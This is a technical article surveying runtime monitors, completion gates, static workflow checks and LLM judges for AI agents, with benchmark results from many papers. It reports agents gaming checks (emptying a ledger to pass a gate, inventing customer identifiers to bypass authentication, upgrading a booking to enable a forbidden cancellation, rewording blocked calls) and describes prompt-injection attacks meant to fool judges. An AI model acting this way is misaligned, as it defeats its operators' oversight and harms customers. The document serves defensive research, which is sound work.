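Suppose the refund agent has paid Alice and the email server is down. Rule B stays temporarily violated, so a gate based only on this verdict would block every attempt to end the session. A mistake in the specification can have the same effect, for example if the rule requires an event called `notify` but the log records the tool call as `send_email`.

Endlessly refusing to let an agent end its session costs money and puts pressure on the agent to pass the check without completing the task. An agent that can't balance a company's accounts might empty the ledger instead. An empty ledger met every condition of one gate that Bhardwaj and colleagues examined.

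A gate can avoid both problems by combining the running verdict with a retry allowance:

1. If the trace satisfies every rule, the session ends as complete.
2. If the rules together are permanently violated, the gate doesn't send the agent back to satisfy them. The session ends as non-compliant, and a person takes over any remaining work.
3. If the rules are only temporarily violated and the allowance isn't used up, the gate returns the missing step to the agent and reduces the allowance by one.
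4. If the allowance is used up, the session ends as non-compliant. The record names the unmet rules and gives the reason for stopping.

If the gate may refuse n times and the agent may make at most m tool calls between attempts to stop, the session ends after at most (n + 1) × m calls. With three refusals and ten calls per attempt, the limit is 40 calls. This limit holds only if tool calls do not reset the count of refusals.

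Retries in one part of the harness can multiply those in another. Joshi's harness tried a failing model request three times in each of up to six rounds, for a maximum of 18 attempts. Joshi therefore recommends limiting the total time and number of attempts spent on each failure, however many parts of the program handle it.

The last step of the procedure matters because a harness that merely gives up may leave the agent's claim of success uncorrected. Deng's Goal-Autopilot avoids this with its STALL state. Claude Code does something similar for helper agents that deliver their reports through a particular tool. If a hook keeps blocking the report, the harness reminds the helper up to three times. The helper then ends without delivering the report through that tool, and the waiting conversation receives a note about the failure. For the refund agent, the record might read "refund paid, notice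 not sent, email server unavailable", so a human colleague would know what to do.

Sending an agent back to work doesn't guarantee a better result, although in Liu's experiment agents supplied the missing evidence in about half of the runs that began with a gap. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, used an outside program to reopen runs that a research agent had declared finished. The agent was trying to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. A run counted as finished only when the outside program recorded a final status.

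In one run, the program rejected the agent's first stopping point and made it try further combinations, but the original model was still the best answer. That is a legitimate research outcome. A gate that accepted only improvements would have kept the agent searching indefinitely or encouraged it to exaggerate a small gain. In another run, the program refused a stop because the agent's improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe individual runs and give no average effect. They also kept a separate category for runs in which the reopening conflicted with the agent's shutdown. The work in those runs might be complete, but the program had not certified it.

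### Agents that carry on after finishing

An agent can also fail by continuing after it has completed its task. *Diagnosing with Insights* calls this a termination miss and distinguishes it from a step loop, in which the agent repeats earlier steps without a reason. The researchers inserted roughly equal numbers of each failure into successful runs, so their data can't show how common either is in practice.

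Rules A, B and C don't catch a termination miss. Suppose the agent verifies Alice, refunds her order and sends the notice, then refunds the same order again and sends another notice. Every rule holds, and Alice has twice the money she was owed. The company needs a prohibition on a second refund:

for every order o: G(refund(o) → not X F refund(o))

An order may be refunded only once. A prefix can break this rule, so the monitor can refuse the second refund. If the company allows partial refunds, the rule should cap the total refunded per order instead.

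The monitor can't end the session as soon as every rule holds, because Alice may have a question about another order. A company could allow a few tool calls after that point and then ask a person whether to continue. Rules against repeating costly actions are more precise than this limit, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

A faulty completion gate can cause unnecessary actions. If the agent emailed Alice a notice but the log didn't record it, the gate sends the agent back to finish the task, and Alice gets a second email. The same mistake with a refund would cost money, so the agent should check the payment system before retrying.

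Work can also continue after the agent's closing message. Claude Code gives its stop hook two lists, one of background tasks still running and one of prompts scheduled for later, such as a recurring "check the build". A script that ignores these lists could mark a session complete while a background command is still changing files. The monitor should keep the trace open until that work has finished or the harness has cancelled it.

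## Comparison with checks made before deployment

A monitor can catch a fault only in a session where the fault occurs. If one branch of an agent's workflow leads to a dead end, the fault stays hidden until a customer's request sends the agent down that branch. A static check looks for such faults in the workflow or plan before the agent runs it.

### What a workflow graph shows

Many developers build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which describe the work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. *Agentproof* extracts these graphs from four frameworks. LangGraph developers declare the nodes and edges, but CrewAI developers supply a list of tasks, so the program has to infer the edges from the tasks' order and dependencies.

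The paper's main example is an email agent. It classifies each message, and a router passes it to a handler for urgent or normal mail. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal mail but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. This graph fits the paper's description:

- start → classify → router
- router → urgent_handler → send → end
- router → normal_handler → draft_response

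Agentproof checks it as follows:

1. It follows the edges forward from the start and marks every node that a session could reach. Here, that is all eight.
2. It follows the edges backward from the end and marks every node from which a session could finish. This gives `end`, `send`, `urgent_handler`, `router`, `classify` and `start`.
3. It compares the two sets. A session could reach `normal_handler` and `draft_response` but could never finish from there.

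A simpler check, for nodes with no outgoing edge, identifies `draft_response` as the cause. The program then prints the path that leads to it. The backward search also finds endless loops, which the simpler check misses. In one brainstorming workflow, the agents take turns in a circle forever, so every agent's node has an outgoing edge but no edge leaves the circle.

Agentproof can also check whether every path to a sensitive tool requires human approval. It deletes every approval node and searches forward again. If a session can still reach the refund tool, some path bypasses approval. Deleting the identity check instead would test Rule A (no refund before identity is verified).

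### Searching every path for a broken rule

For more general rules about order, Agentproof searches the *product* of the graph and the rule's automaton, the same kind of machine that a monitor can use for its prefix check. The search explores pairs of a node and an automaton state. The refund node may appear in several pairs, because a session can arrive there with or without an identity check. A graph with V nodes and an automaton with Q states have at most V × Q pairs, so the search always finishes, even if loops give the graph infinitely many paths.

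Suppose the refund agent's workflow has two shortcuts. Customers who are logged in skip the identity check, and customers who have opted out of email get no notice. The search would find the following:

| Path | Rule A | Rule B (a notice follows every refund) | What Agentproof's method reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, router, verify, refund, notify, end | satisfied | satisfied | nothing |
| start, router, refund | permanently violated | notice missing | a violation of Rule A |
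| start, router, verify, refund, end | satisfied | notice missing | nothing |

The third path breaks Rule B, but the method doesn't report it. According to the proofs in the paper's appendix, the search raises an alarm only if the automaton enters its permanent "violated" state, and Agentproof's substitute for Rule B enters that state only when a second refund follows the first with no notice in between. If the search also reported every exit that a session can reach with a notice missing, it would find all such paths at once, whereas a monitor finds them one session at a time.

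The paper's evaluation doesn't fully match its appendix. The evaluation reports that the search flagged a missing human review after a drafted email. The automaton in the appendix raises this alarm only on a path with two drafts and no review between them, and the paper doesn't state whether the workflow has such a path.

Agentproof's rule language also has no direct form for "before", so a developer would struggle to write Rule A in it. One of the test rules is supposed to require approval for deployments, but its formula, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval *after* the deployment.

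Nor do the graph's events include results. A path through the `verify` node counts as verified even if the customer fails the check.

### What the evaluation found

The researchers tested Agentproof on 18 small workflows they had written themselves, including some with known mistakes. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one an unreachable exit, one a router with the wrong kind of edge, and one a tool node with no declared tool. Ten had no human approval step, though some arguably didn't need one. The tests show what Agentproof can detect, but they don't measure how common such defects are in real agents. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

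The rule language could express all 15 test rules, but the same team wrote the rules and the language. The researchers also simulated ten random sessions per workflow, which missed one violation that the product search found. Speed is not a problem, since the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph with 5,000 nodes and the largest workflow in the study had only 12.

Extraction is less reliable. In LangGraph, the program recognises a human approval by the word "human" in the node's name, so a node called `supervisor_approval` would count as a model call and cause a false alarm. Worse, a model call named `humanize_reply` might count as an approval.

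The search also treats every combination of branches as possible. Suppose one router skips the identity check for requests that involve no payment, and a later router skips the refund for the same requests. The graph then contains a path that skips the check but issues the refund, although no session can take it. Agentproof would report this path as a violation, and the paper doesn't measure how often such false alarms occur.

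Some evidence suggests that workflows that pass a static check also perform better. In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model states what each step needs and produces. A program then checks that, if the model performs each step correctly, earlier steps supply whatever later steps need. In one rejected workflow, a step had to verify a bug fix but had no access to the earlier conversation about it, a flaw that a search for dead ends would not have found.

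On 50 hard software problems, workflows that passed solved an average of 58.3%, compared with 43.5% for workflows that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each group contained only three workflows per benchmark, so one unusually good or bad workflow could explain much of the difference. A manual review found errors in 36 of the model's 1,460 step descriptions, and correcting them changed no verdict.

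### Known paths and unknown ones

If the extracted graph is accurate and a sound search finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule, including paths that sessions rarely take. Monitoring past sessions can't establish this. But a monitor also works when nobody has mapped the path in advance, which is usually the case with a coding agent.

The graph of a plain agent loop has one model node, with edges to every tool and back, and one edge to the exit. Every node can reach the exit, so the structural checks pass. The product search immediately finds a violation of Rule A, because the graph allows the model to request a refund first. Both results are correct, but they are almost no help in predicting what the agent will do. In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 of 38 studies check an agent before it acts, and most of those methods need a finite graph specified in advance.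 Some frameworks let the graph change during a session, in which case the check has to run again.

The two approaches also check different things about termination. Agentproof shows that every reachable step has at least one path to an exit, but the agent may never take such a path. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains why this matters more for agents than for ordinary business processes. A loop in a business process exits on a condition that its designer wrote, whereas an agent's loop may exit only if the model produces a particular value, and the loop may therefore never end.

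Other static checks look for a limit on the loop. The checker in *λ_A* (2026) reports an error if a loop has no terminating branch and no other way to stop. In 663 agent configurations from GitHub, the researchers found six of these other ways to stop, including caps on iterations (in 86 configurations) and a search for a closing phrase in the model's output. A cap guarantees that the loop ends, but the search again depends on the model, which has to produce the phrase.

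*Bounded Loops*, the paper that describes the empty-ledger gate, deliberately proves only that its workflow graphs always stop. A stronger property, called soundness, requires that every case can finish properly. Because the paper's graphs can send failed work back for repair and restore the budget it has used, soundness is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can check it for every graph. A separate check during the run determines whether the work is complete.

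| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a session reach an exit from every step? | a search of the graph |
| Will every session stop? | a proof that every loop has a limit |
| Does every path to an exit satisfy the rules? | a product search that counts unmet obligations at exits |
| May this session end now? | a monitor that evaluates the rules on its trace |

### Checking a plan and then monitoring it

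A static check can also examine a workflow that a language model has just written. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), a model writes a workflow for several agents, and a program validates it before any of them start. The method guarantees that the agents will never all be stuck waiting for one another. It does not yet handle a model call that never returns.

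*Soteria* does something similar for a single agent's tool calls, and also monitors the session:

1. Once per domain, a language model drafts the rules and a contract for each tool, which gives the conditions that must hold before and after a call. People then check and correct the drafts. This took a few hours per benchmark.
2. For each request, the model writes a plan, which is a graph whose branches have explicit conditions.
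3. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path satisfies the rules.
4. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times. After that, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.
5. During the session, the agent sees the remaining steps, and a monitor checks each call. When the task ends, the monitor evaluates every rule on the final trace.

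In the paper's example, an airline agent plans to look up a booking and cancel it if it is no more than 24 hours old. The airline's policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Dafny keeps a symbolic log of the calls on each path. The log for the path to the cancellation doesn't contain this check, so Soteria rejects the plan before the agent acts.

This verification is more precise than Agentproof's search because it covers arguments, results and branch conditions. It can require the check to be for the same booking and to have returned "true". It would also detect a plan that had branches for bookings under and over 24 hours old, but none for bookings exactly 24 hours old.

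Soteria also handles obligations at the end of a plan correctly. One rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, which has the same form as Rule B. Dafny evaluates the rules at every point where the plan can end, including those where it gives up, so a plan fails if it can end without reading back a file it wrote. Plans can't contain loops, so every path is finite. In a conversation, the model writes a new plan at each turn.

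Agents do not always follow their plans. If a customer wants to cancel one booking and also asks about another, Soteria's strict mode blocks the lookup of the second booking because it isn't in the plan. In the default mode, the plan is only guidance, and the monitor allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

### Soteria's results

The plan is supposed to help an agent recover when the monitor blocks a call. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study of two open-weight models in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they invented customer identifiers to get past authentication.

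Soteria's researchers tested it on 164 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work with files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec and two other runtime guardrails. In the results below, a run succeeds if it completes the task and breaks no rule. Each cell gives the best of the four comparison methods, then Soteria:

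| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

Soteria's runs broke no rules but, as with Agent-C, the researchers scored them against the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added others while reviewing the results.

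Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail task and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that named the next step, it made the change in all of them.

Some of the gains are less certain. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail, counting those where it broke rules, and 18.6% with Soteria.

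The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| with plan verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| with reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan made little difference on its own, since the agent could still depart from it. The monitor removed all the violations and produced the largest gain in success. The study doesn't include the same monitor without a plan, so its results don't show how much the verified plan adds. With the sub-plans, which cover standard procedures such as cancellation, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

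The evidence about session endings is limited. Only two of the 98 rules in the three benchmarks are obligations. Both are in Toolathlon and require the agent to read a file back after changing it. Gemini made 281 file writes there without a guardrail and 62 with Soteria, so it may have met these obligations partly by writing less. The paper also doesn't describe what happens to a session that fails the final check.

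Planning at every turn is expensive. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than half as much as an unguarded agent with Opus.

Neither the plan check nor the monitor can make up for a missing rule. In one unguarded run, an agent upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which the policy forbids, according to the paper. The formal rules allow any business-class booking to be cancelled if the customer hasn't flown. An agent could therefore still use this workaround if it upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked whether the customer had flown.

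### Verifying the monitor itself

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify the program that checks the agent's actions instead of the agent's workflow. The offline phase has four steps:

1. A language model turns a safety request, such as "no emails outside the company", into a short Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes the formal conditions that the function must meet.
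2. The system lists ambiguities in the request. The user resolves them, or the model picks the most plausible reading.
3. The model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the conditions and tries again, up to a limit.

In the online phase, the function checks each action before the agent takes it. Another model call extracts the function's inputs, such as the list of recipients, from the agent's text. The proof doesn't cover this extraction, so a correct function can approve a forbidden email if the model misses a recipient. The conditions can also be wrong, so Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check them.

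Dantas and colleagues consider VeriGuard the closest of their 38 studies to combining a complete check with plans made during the session. VeriGuard's function is finite and fixed in advance, so a verifier can analyse it, while the agent remains free to choose its actions.

On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. Without a defence, the rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 51.9%. Formal verification may have contributed little to this reduction. When the researchers added the steps one at a time, the first version of the function reduced the rate to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore can't show whether formal verification prevents attacks that the earlier steps would miss.

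The researchers also compared ways of responding to a violation, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| end the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

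Every test included an attack, so ending the task always meant failing it. Most of the completed tasks came from asking the agent for a new plan, but this didn't stop every attack, because the agent could still carry out the unsafe action. Combining the request with a block stopped the attacks and still let the agent complete those tasks.

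## Comparison with guardrail classifiers and LLM judges

Suppose the refund agent verifies Alice, refunds her order and sends a notice that reads, "Your refund is on its way. Complain again and we'll close your account." Rules A, B and C all hold, because the trace records only that a notice went out. A guardrail classifier or an LLM judge that reads the message could catch the threat without a specific rule about threats.

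### What each checker reads and needs

A guardrail classifier can read one message, one proposed tool call or a whole trace. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, gives them the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final response, and has them judge whether the trace is safe. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a classifier to judge single steps as well as whole traces, and also tests it inside a running agent loop.

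A classifier learns from labelled examples, so the company using it doesn't need a specification. But a general classifier isn't trained to flag a refund made without an identity check, because that is one company's rule. Some newer classifiers therefore take a written policy as input along with the trace. *UniGuard* (2026) describes two benchmarks for this ability, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt that explains what to look for.

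A monitor always returns the same verdict for the same events, while language models are less consistent. *LPG* (2026) tested DynaGuard, a classifier that reads a written policy and answers without reasoning first. Reordering the policy's rules changed DynaGuard's accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points. Classifiers that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate but more than ten times slower.

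| | Temporal monitor | Guardrail classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | typed events | a message, a call or a trace | any text that fits in the prompt |
| Needs in advance | formal rules and a program that extracts events | labelled training examples, sometimes a written policy | a prompt, usually with a written policy |
| Repeats its verdict? | yes, on the same events | usually, but reordering the policy can change it | not always, since its output can vary between runs |
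| Typical errors | missing rules, mislabelled events | unfamiliar kinds of harm, harmless text that resembles harm | patterns of events far apart, many rules at once |

### The case for classifiers

In most of R-Judge's unsafe records, the harm lies in what the text says, so five generic approval rules replayed on the collection reach an F1 score of only 34%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. *AgentDoG* (2026), a family of classifiers for agent traces, reached 92.7% with a 4-billion-parameter version. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, used as judges, scored 91.8% and 95.3%. Rules written for these tasks would do better than the generic ones, but it is hard to see what formula would detect bad medical advice.

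A classifier's performance depends heavily on its training data. Most older classifiers were trained on single prompts or short dialogues, and general-purpose models clearly outperformed them on agent traces. ShieldGemma, for example, caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe traces.

LLM judges also handle unanticipated cases better than hand-written rules do. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter with 170 hand-written rules, mostly about single actions such as shell commands. It gave the right verdict on 95.0% of 300 scenarios that came with the system. A later paper, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), tested hand-written rules on unfamiliar scenarios, where they were only 48% accurate. A general LLM judge was about 84% to 85% accurate and blocked almost no harmless actions.

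Yang's filter can also consult a judge, but to save money it does so only for calls that the rules have already marked as doubtful. The stricter of the two verdicts then applies. If the rules allow a dangerous call, however, the filter doesn't send it to the judge.

A classifier's alarm may be less useful than a monitor's to whoever has to fix the problem. A monitor identifies the broken rule and the event that broke it. *ATBench* includes two examples in which all four models tested correctly flagged a trace as unsafe but gave the wrong type of failure.

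### Judges and the order of events

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* compares LLM judges directly with a monitor. In the paper's system, TRAC, a language model labels each step with the propositions that are true at that step, such as "the agent took the knife". An ordinary program then applies the rules by formula progression.

The researchers collected logs from agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal in a text adventure and took measurements in a simulated laboratory. The agents had rules to follow, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 or examining an item right after taking it. Each judge had to find every violation in a log. Some judges received only the log and the rules, some also saw worked examples, and some also received a correct list of which propositions were true at each step.

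TRAC had the highest average F1 score in all three environments, over 40 runs per method. With a small model as the labeller, it matched or beat much larger models used as judges. Giving the judges correct propositions did not reliably help, which suggests they had trouble applying the rules rather than recognising the events.

The comparison favours TRAC somewhat because the correct answers came from running TRAC's own algorithm on perfect labels. Any unclear wording in a rule therefore counted only against the judges. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges probably do better.

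A second experiment tested temporal reasoning on its own. The researchers generated traces of random observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, and asked models whether each complete trace satisfied a rule. The simple rule was F(A and X F B), meaning A happens and B happens at some later step. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models stayed accurate as the gap grew to 1,000 steps.

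When a rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, the strongest models also became less accurate as the gap grew. Checking up to 20 rules at once or adding irrelevant facts to each step caused similar problems.

Rule A is closer to the simple rule, so a strong judge might check it reliably on its own. The case for a monitor is stronger when a company has dozens of rules. The judges in this experiment had no tools. A judge that could write a short program to search the log would avoid many of these errors, but that program would be a monitor.

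TRAC would need changes to serve as a completion gate. It treats a trace as the start of an infinite one, so a notice could always come later, and the verdict on Rule B remains "not violated or satisfied yet" even after the agent has stopped. The truck and cooking tests used only rules that a prefix can break.

The same division of work suits conversations. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for attempts to draw a harmful answer out of a model over several messages. Its propositions describe the user's message, the model's reply and the history, such as whether an earlier objective is still active. Each formula describes a *bad* conversation, so the monitor raises an alarm when the trace satisfies it. A formula in this style might be:

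F(harmful_goal and F gives_instructions)

This means the user reveals a harmful goal and the model gives instructions then or later. *SpecGuard* also reports which messages produced the match. The corresponding prohibition uses a past-time operator: G(gives_instructions → not O harmful_goal). To check it, a program only has to remember whether the user has revealed a harmful goal. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which checks an agent's plan before the plan runs, keeps this kind of memory as a proposition that becomes true when an action such as a confirmation occurs and stays true afterward.

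### What a fallible judge can guarantee

Some rules need a judge because they depend on meaning. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends email and money under three policies:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a daily cap.
- It sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

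A program can check the cap and the revocation exactly, but the email policy depends on whether a text contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can assess.

Ray proves exactly which policies a monitor can enforce when it must decide before each irreversible call and all the facts it receives are correct. Enforcing a policy here means stopping every violation without ever interfering with a compliant run. A monitor can do this if and only if the policy is a prohibition and the monitor's states, stored values and counters are enough to determine whether the trace so far has violated it. As in Schneider's proof, the monitor therefore cannot enforce obligations such as "every payment leads to a confirmation".

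A developer may also want to know whether a set of rules can ever be broken, since rules that never fire are useless. Ray shows that no program can answer this in general if the rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. The question is decidable if counters can only rise and the language meets some further restrictions. The restricted language can still express spending caps, identity checks before access and a ban on sending after revocation.

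When a judge supplies a fact, the monitor's guarantee becomes a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Suppose the judge scores each email for how likely it is to contain personal data, and the monitor blocks emails above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, every tolerated miss rate has a minimum false-alarm rate. Getting below that minimum requires better information, because no choice of threshold or combination of scores can do it with the same information.

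One of Ray's tests shows how much a judge's performance can depend on the information it receives. The judges scored pairs of identical tool calls with identical instructions. Only the stated source of the instruction differed, which was either the user or a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. Without the source, no judge could do better than chance. With it, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, and one with 3 billion did so in 56.1%.

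Ray also measured the trade-off for 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them attacks. To keep misses below 10%, a judge based on Gemma 2 9B had to block 78% of the harmless instructions. To keep misses below 5%, every judge had to block everything. These figures probably make judges look worse than they are, because the instructions came without context and each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 attacks. With so few attacks, the calibration method can't certify a miss rate of 5% for any judge that doesn't block everything.

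Attackers can also include text meant to mislead the judge. When Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the attacks, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A monitor that accepts approvals only from the company's approval system would ignore such a claim.

### How small error rates add up

If a judge checks every call, even a low rate of false alarms can interrupt many sessions. Let a be the chance of a false alarm on one harmless call. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is 1 − (1 − a)^n:

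| False alarms per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless call in a hundred would therefore interrupt 39% of harmless 50-call sessions. To interrupt only 5%, it could wrongly flag only one harmless call in a thousand. Real errors tend to cluster, since a judge that wrongly flags one routine call will probably flag similar calls too. The false alarms then fall in fewer sessions, so the true share of interrupted sessions is likely to be lower than the formula gives.

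Misses add up in the same way. If 2% of calls are violations and the judge misses a tenth of them, about 9.5% of 50-call sessions contain a missed violation. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms increases misses. A classifier that judges each finished trace once avoids this buildup, but its verdict comes too late to block anything.

These calculations also assume that a block doesn't change what the agent does, but an agent may reword a blocked call and try again. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each version, the violation has a 41% chance of getting through in five attempts. A monitor that enforces Rule A blocks the unverified refund every time.

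Ray proves that tests without blocking can't settle this question. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, and the judge can have the same error rates on both. But after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. A developer therefore has to test the agent with blocking switched on.

Ray did this with a small agent on AgentDojo, using 949 runs per setting:

| Setting | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
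|---|---|---|---|
| no judge | 45 (4.7%) | none | 25.4% |
| judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes these 22 attacks as evidence that blocking changes the agent's behaviour. Some may reflect variation between runs, unless the agent's output was deterministic.

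### Letting a classifier supply the facts

A system can use a classifier and a monitor together, each for what it does better. The classifier detects whether a text contains a secret or a complaint, and the monitor checks whether events occur in the required order.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* tests a simple version on its incident-response agent. A temporal monitor requires a recent approval and a recent backup before a repair. It also blocks any report that the application has classified as secret, but it never sees the text. A content monitor reads each report and its destination but has no history. The researchers ran seven scripted sessions with different monitors switched on:

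| Monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| content only | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the content monitor let through a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. The temporal monitor let through a report to a forbidden destination, because it had no access to the destination, and a secret report that the application had wrongly classified as harmless. The content monitor caught the secret report because it checked the text itself, but it only searched for a fixed string. The test therefore shows how the two monitors complement each other but doesn't measure how well a real classifier would find secrets.

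The paper also states when a monitor has enough information to decide correctly. If two histories require different verdicts but look the same to the monitor, no rule can judge both correctly. In one test, the agent had approval to report on incident A but tried to report on incident B. The monitor allowed the report when the researchers hid the incident numbers from it.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuation flights. They cover where aircraft and data may go, order and deadlines, and what texts mean. In one attack, the agent obtains protected medical status for a flight, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list so that the free text mentions ammunition, and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable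 on its own, but the combined monitor refuses the crossing.

The researchers tested nine attacks and nine harmless sessions:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| location and order | 56% | 0% |
| order and text | 44% | 0% |
| location and text | 33% | 0% |
| location and order, with correct labels supplied | 33% | 0% |
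| all three, blocking only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| all three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% | 0% |
| a filter that judges each call without history | 67% | 33% |

A third of the attacks still succeeded when the existing records had correct labels but there was no text check. Nobody can label a summary before the agent writes it, so the text check has to run during the session.

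The same team designed the attacks and the rules, and nine attacks are too few to estimate a rate. In 400 randomised variations, the combined monitor missed no attacks and raised no false alarms, but the variations came from the same families of attack. The monitor may still interrupt ordinary missions. When a small Llama model planned the missions without any attack, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission, although only one of twelve missions had ended in a violation without the monitor.

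*PL-Guard* (2026) passes probabilities to the rules instead of yes-or-no labels. A language model estimates how likely each fact is, and a program in ProbLog, a logic language with probabilities, calculates the chance of a violation. For example, if an email has an 80% chance of containing personal data and, independently, a 50% chance of going to an outsider, the chance that both are true is 40%. On XSTest, a benchmark of single exchanges, *PL-Guard* let through 0.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 6.0% for an LLM judge. But it refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge. Separating the facts from the rules made the system stricter, but these figures don't show that it made better decisions overall.

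### How the classifier's errors reach the verdict

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* proves that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct, but the proof assumes that the labels are perfect. In the cooking and laboratory tasks, most labelling models were about 98% accurate. In the truck task, all six were between 77% and 79% accurate. A larger model didn't help, which suggests that some of the propositions were hard to determine from the text.

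A temporal rule can also extend the effect of a single error. Suppose the refund agent's company adds a rule that every complaint must lead to the offer of a supervisor, or G(complaint → F offer_supervisor). A classifier reads each message and labels complaints and offers:

| Classifier's error | Effect on the session |
|---|---|
| it misses a real complaint | the rule never applies, and the session can end without an offer |
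| it labels a harmless message as a complaint | the completion gate sends the agent back to offer a supervisor nobody wanted |
| it labels "our supervisors are busy" as an offer | the gate accepts the session although the customer received no offer |

If the classifier wrongly labels 1% of harmless messages as complaints, and its errors are independent, about 18% of sessions with 20 harmless messages will have at least one message mislabeled as a complaint. The monitor will treat that message as a complaint even if it applies the rule correctly.

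The right threshold for a classifier depends on how the rule uses the fact it detects. If the classifier wrongly detects a secret in a message, it delays the message, but if it misses a secret, the secret leaks. If it wrongly detects a supervisor's approval, that is the dangerous error because it permits an action the supervisor didn't approve. The monitor should use the company's own record of an approval or identity check where one exists, and reserve the classifier for facts that exist only in text.

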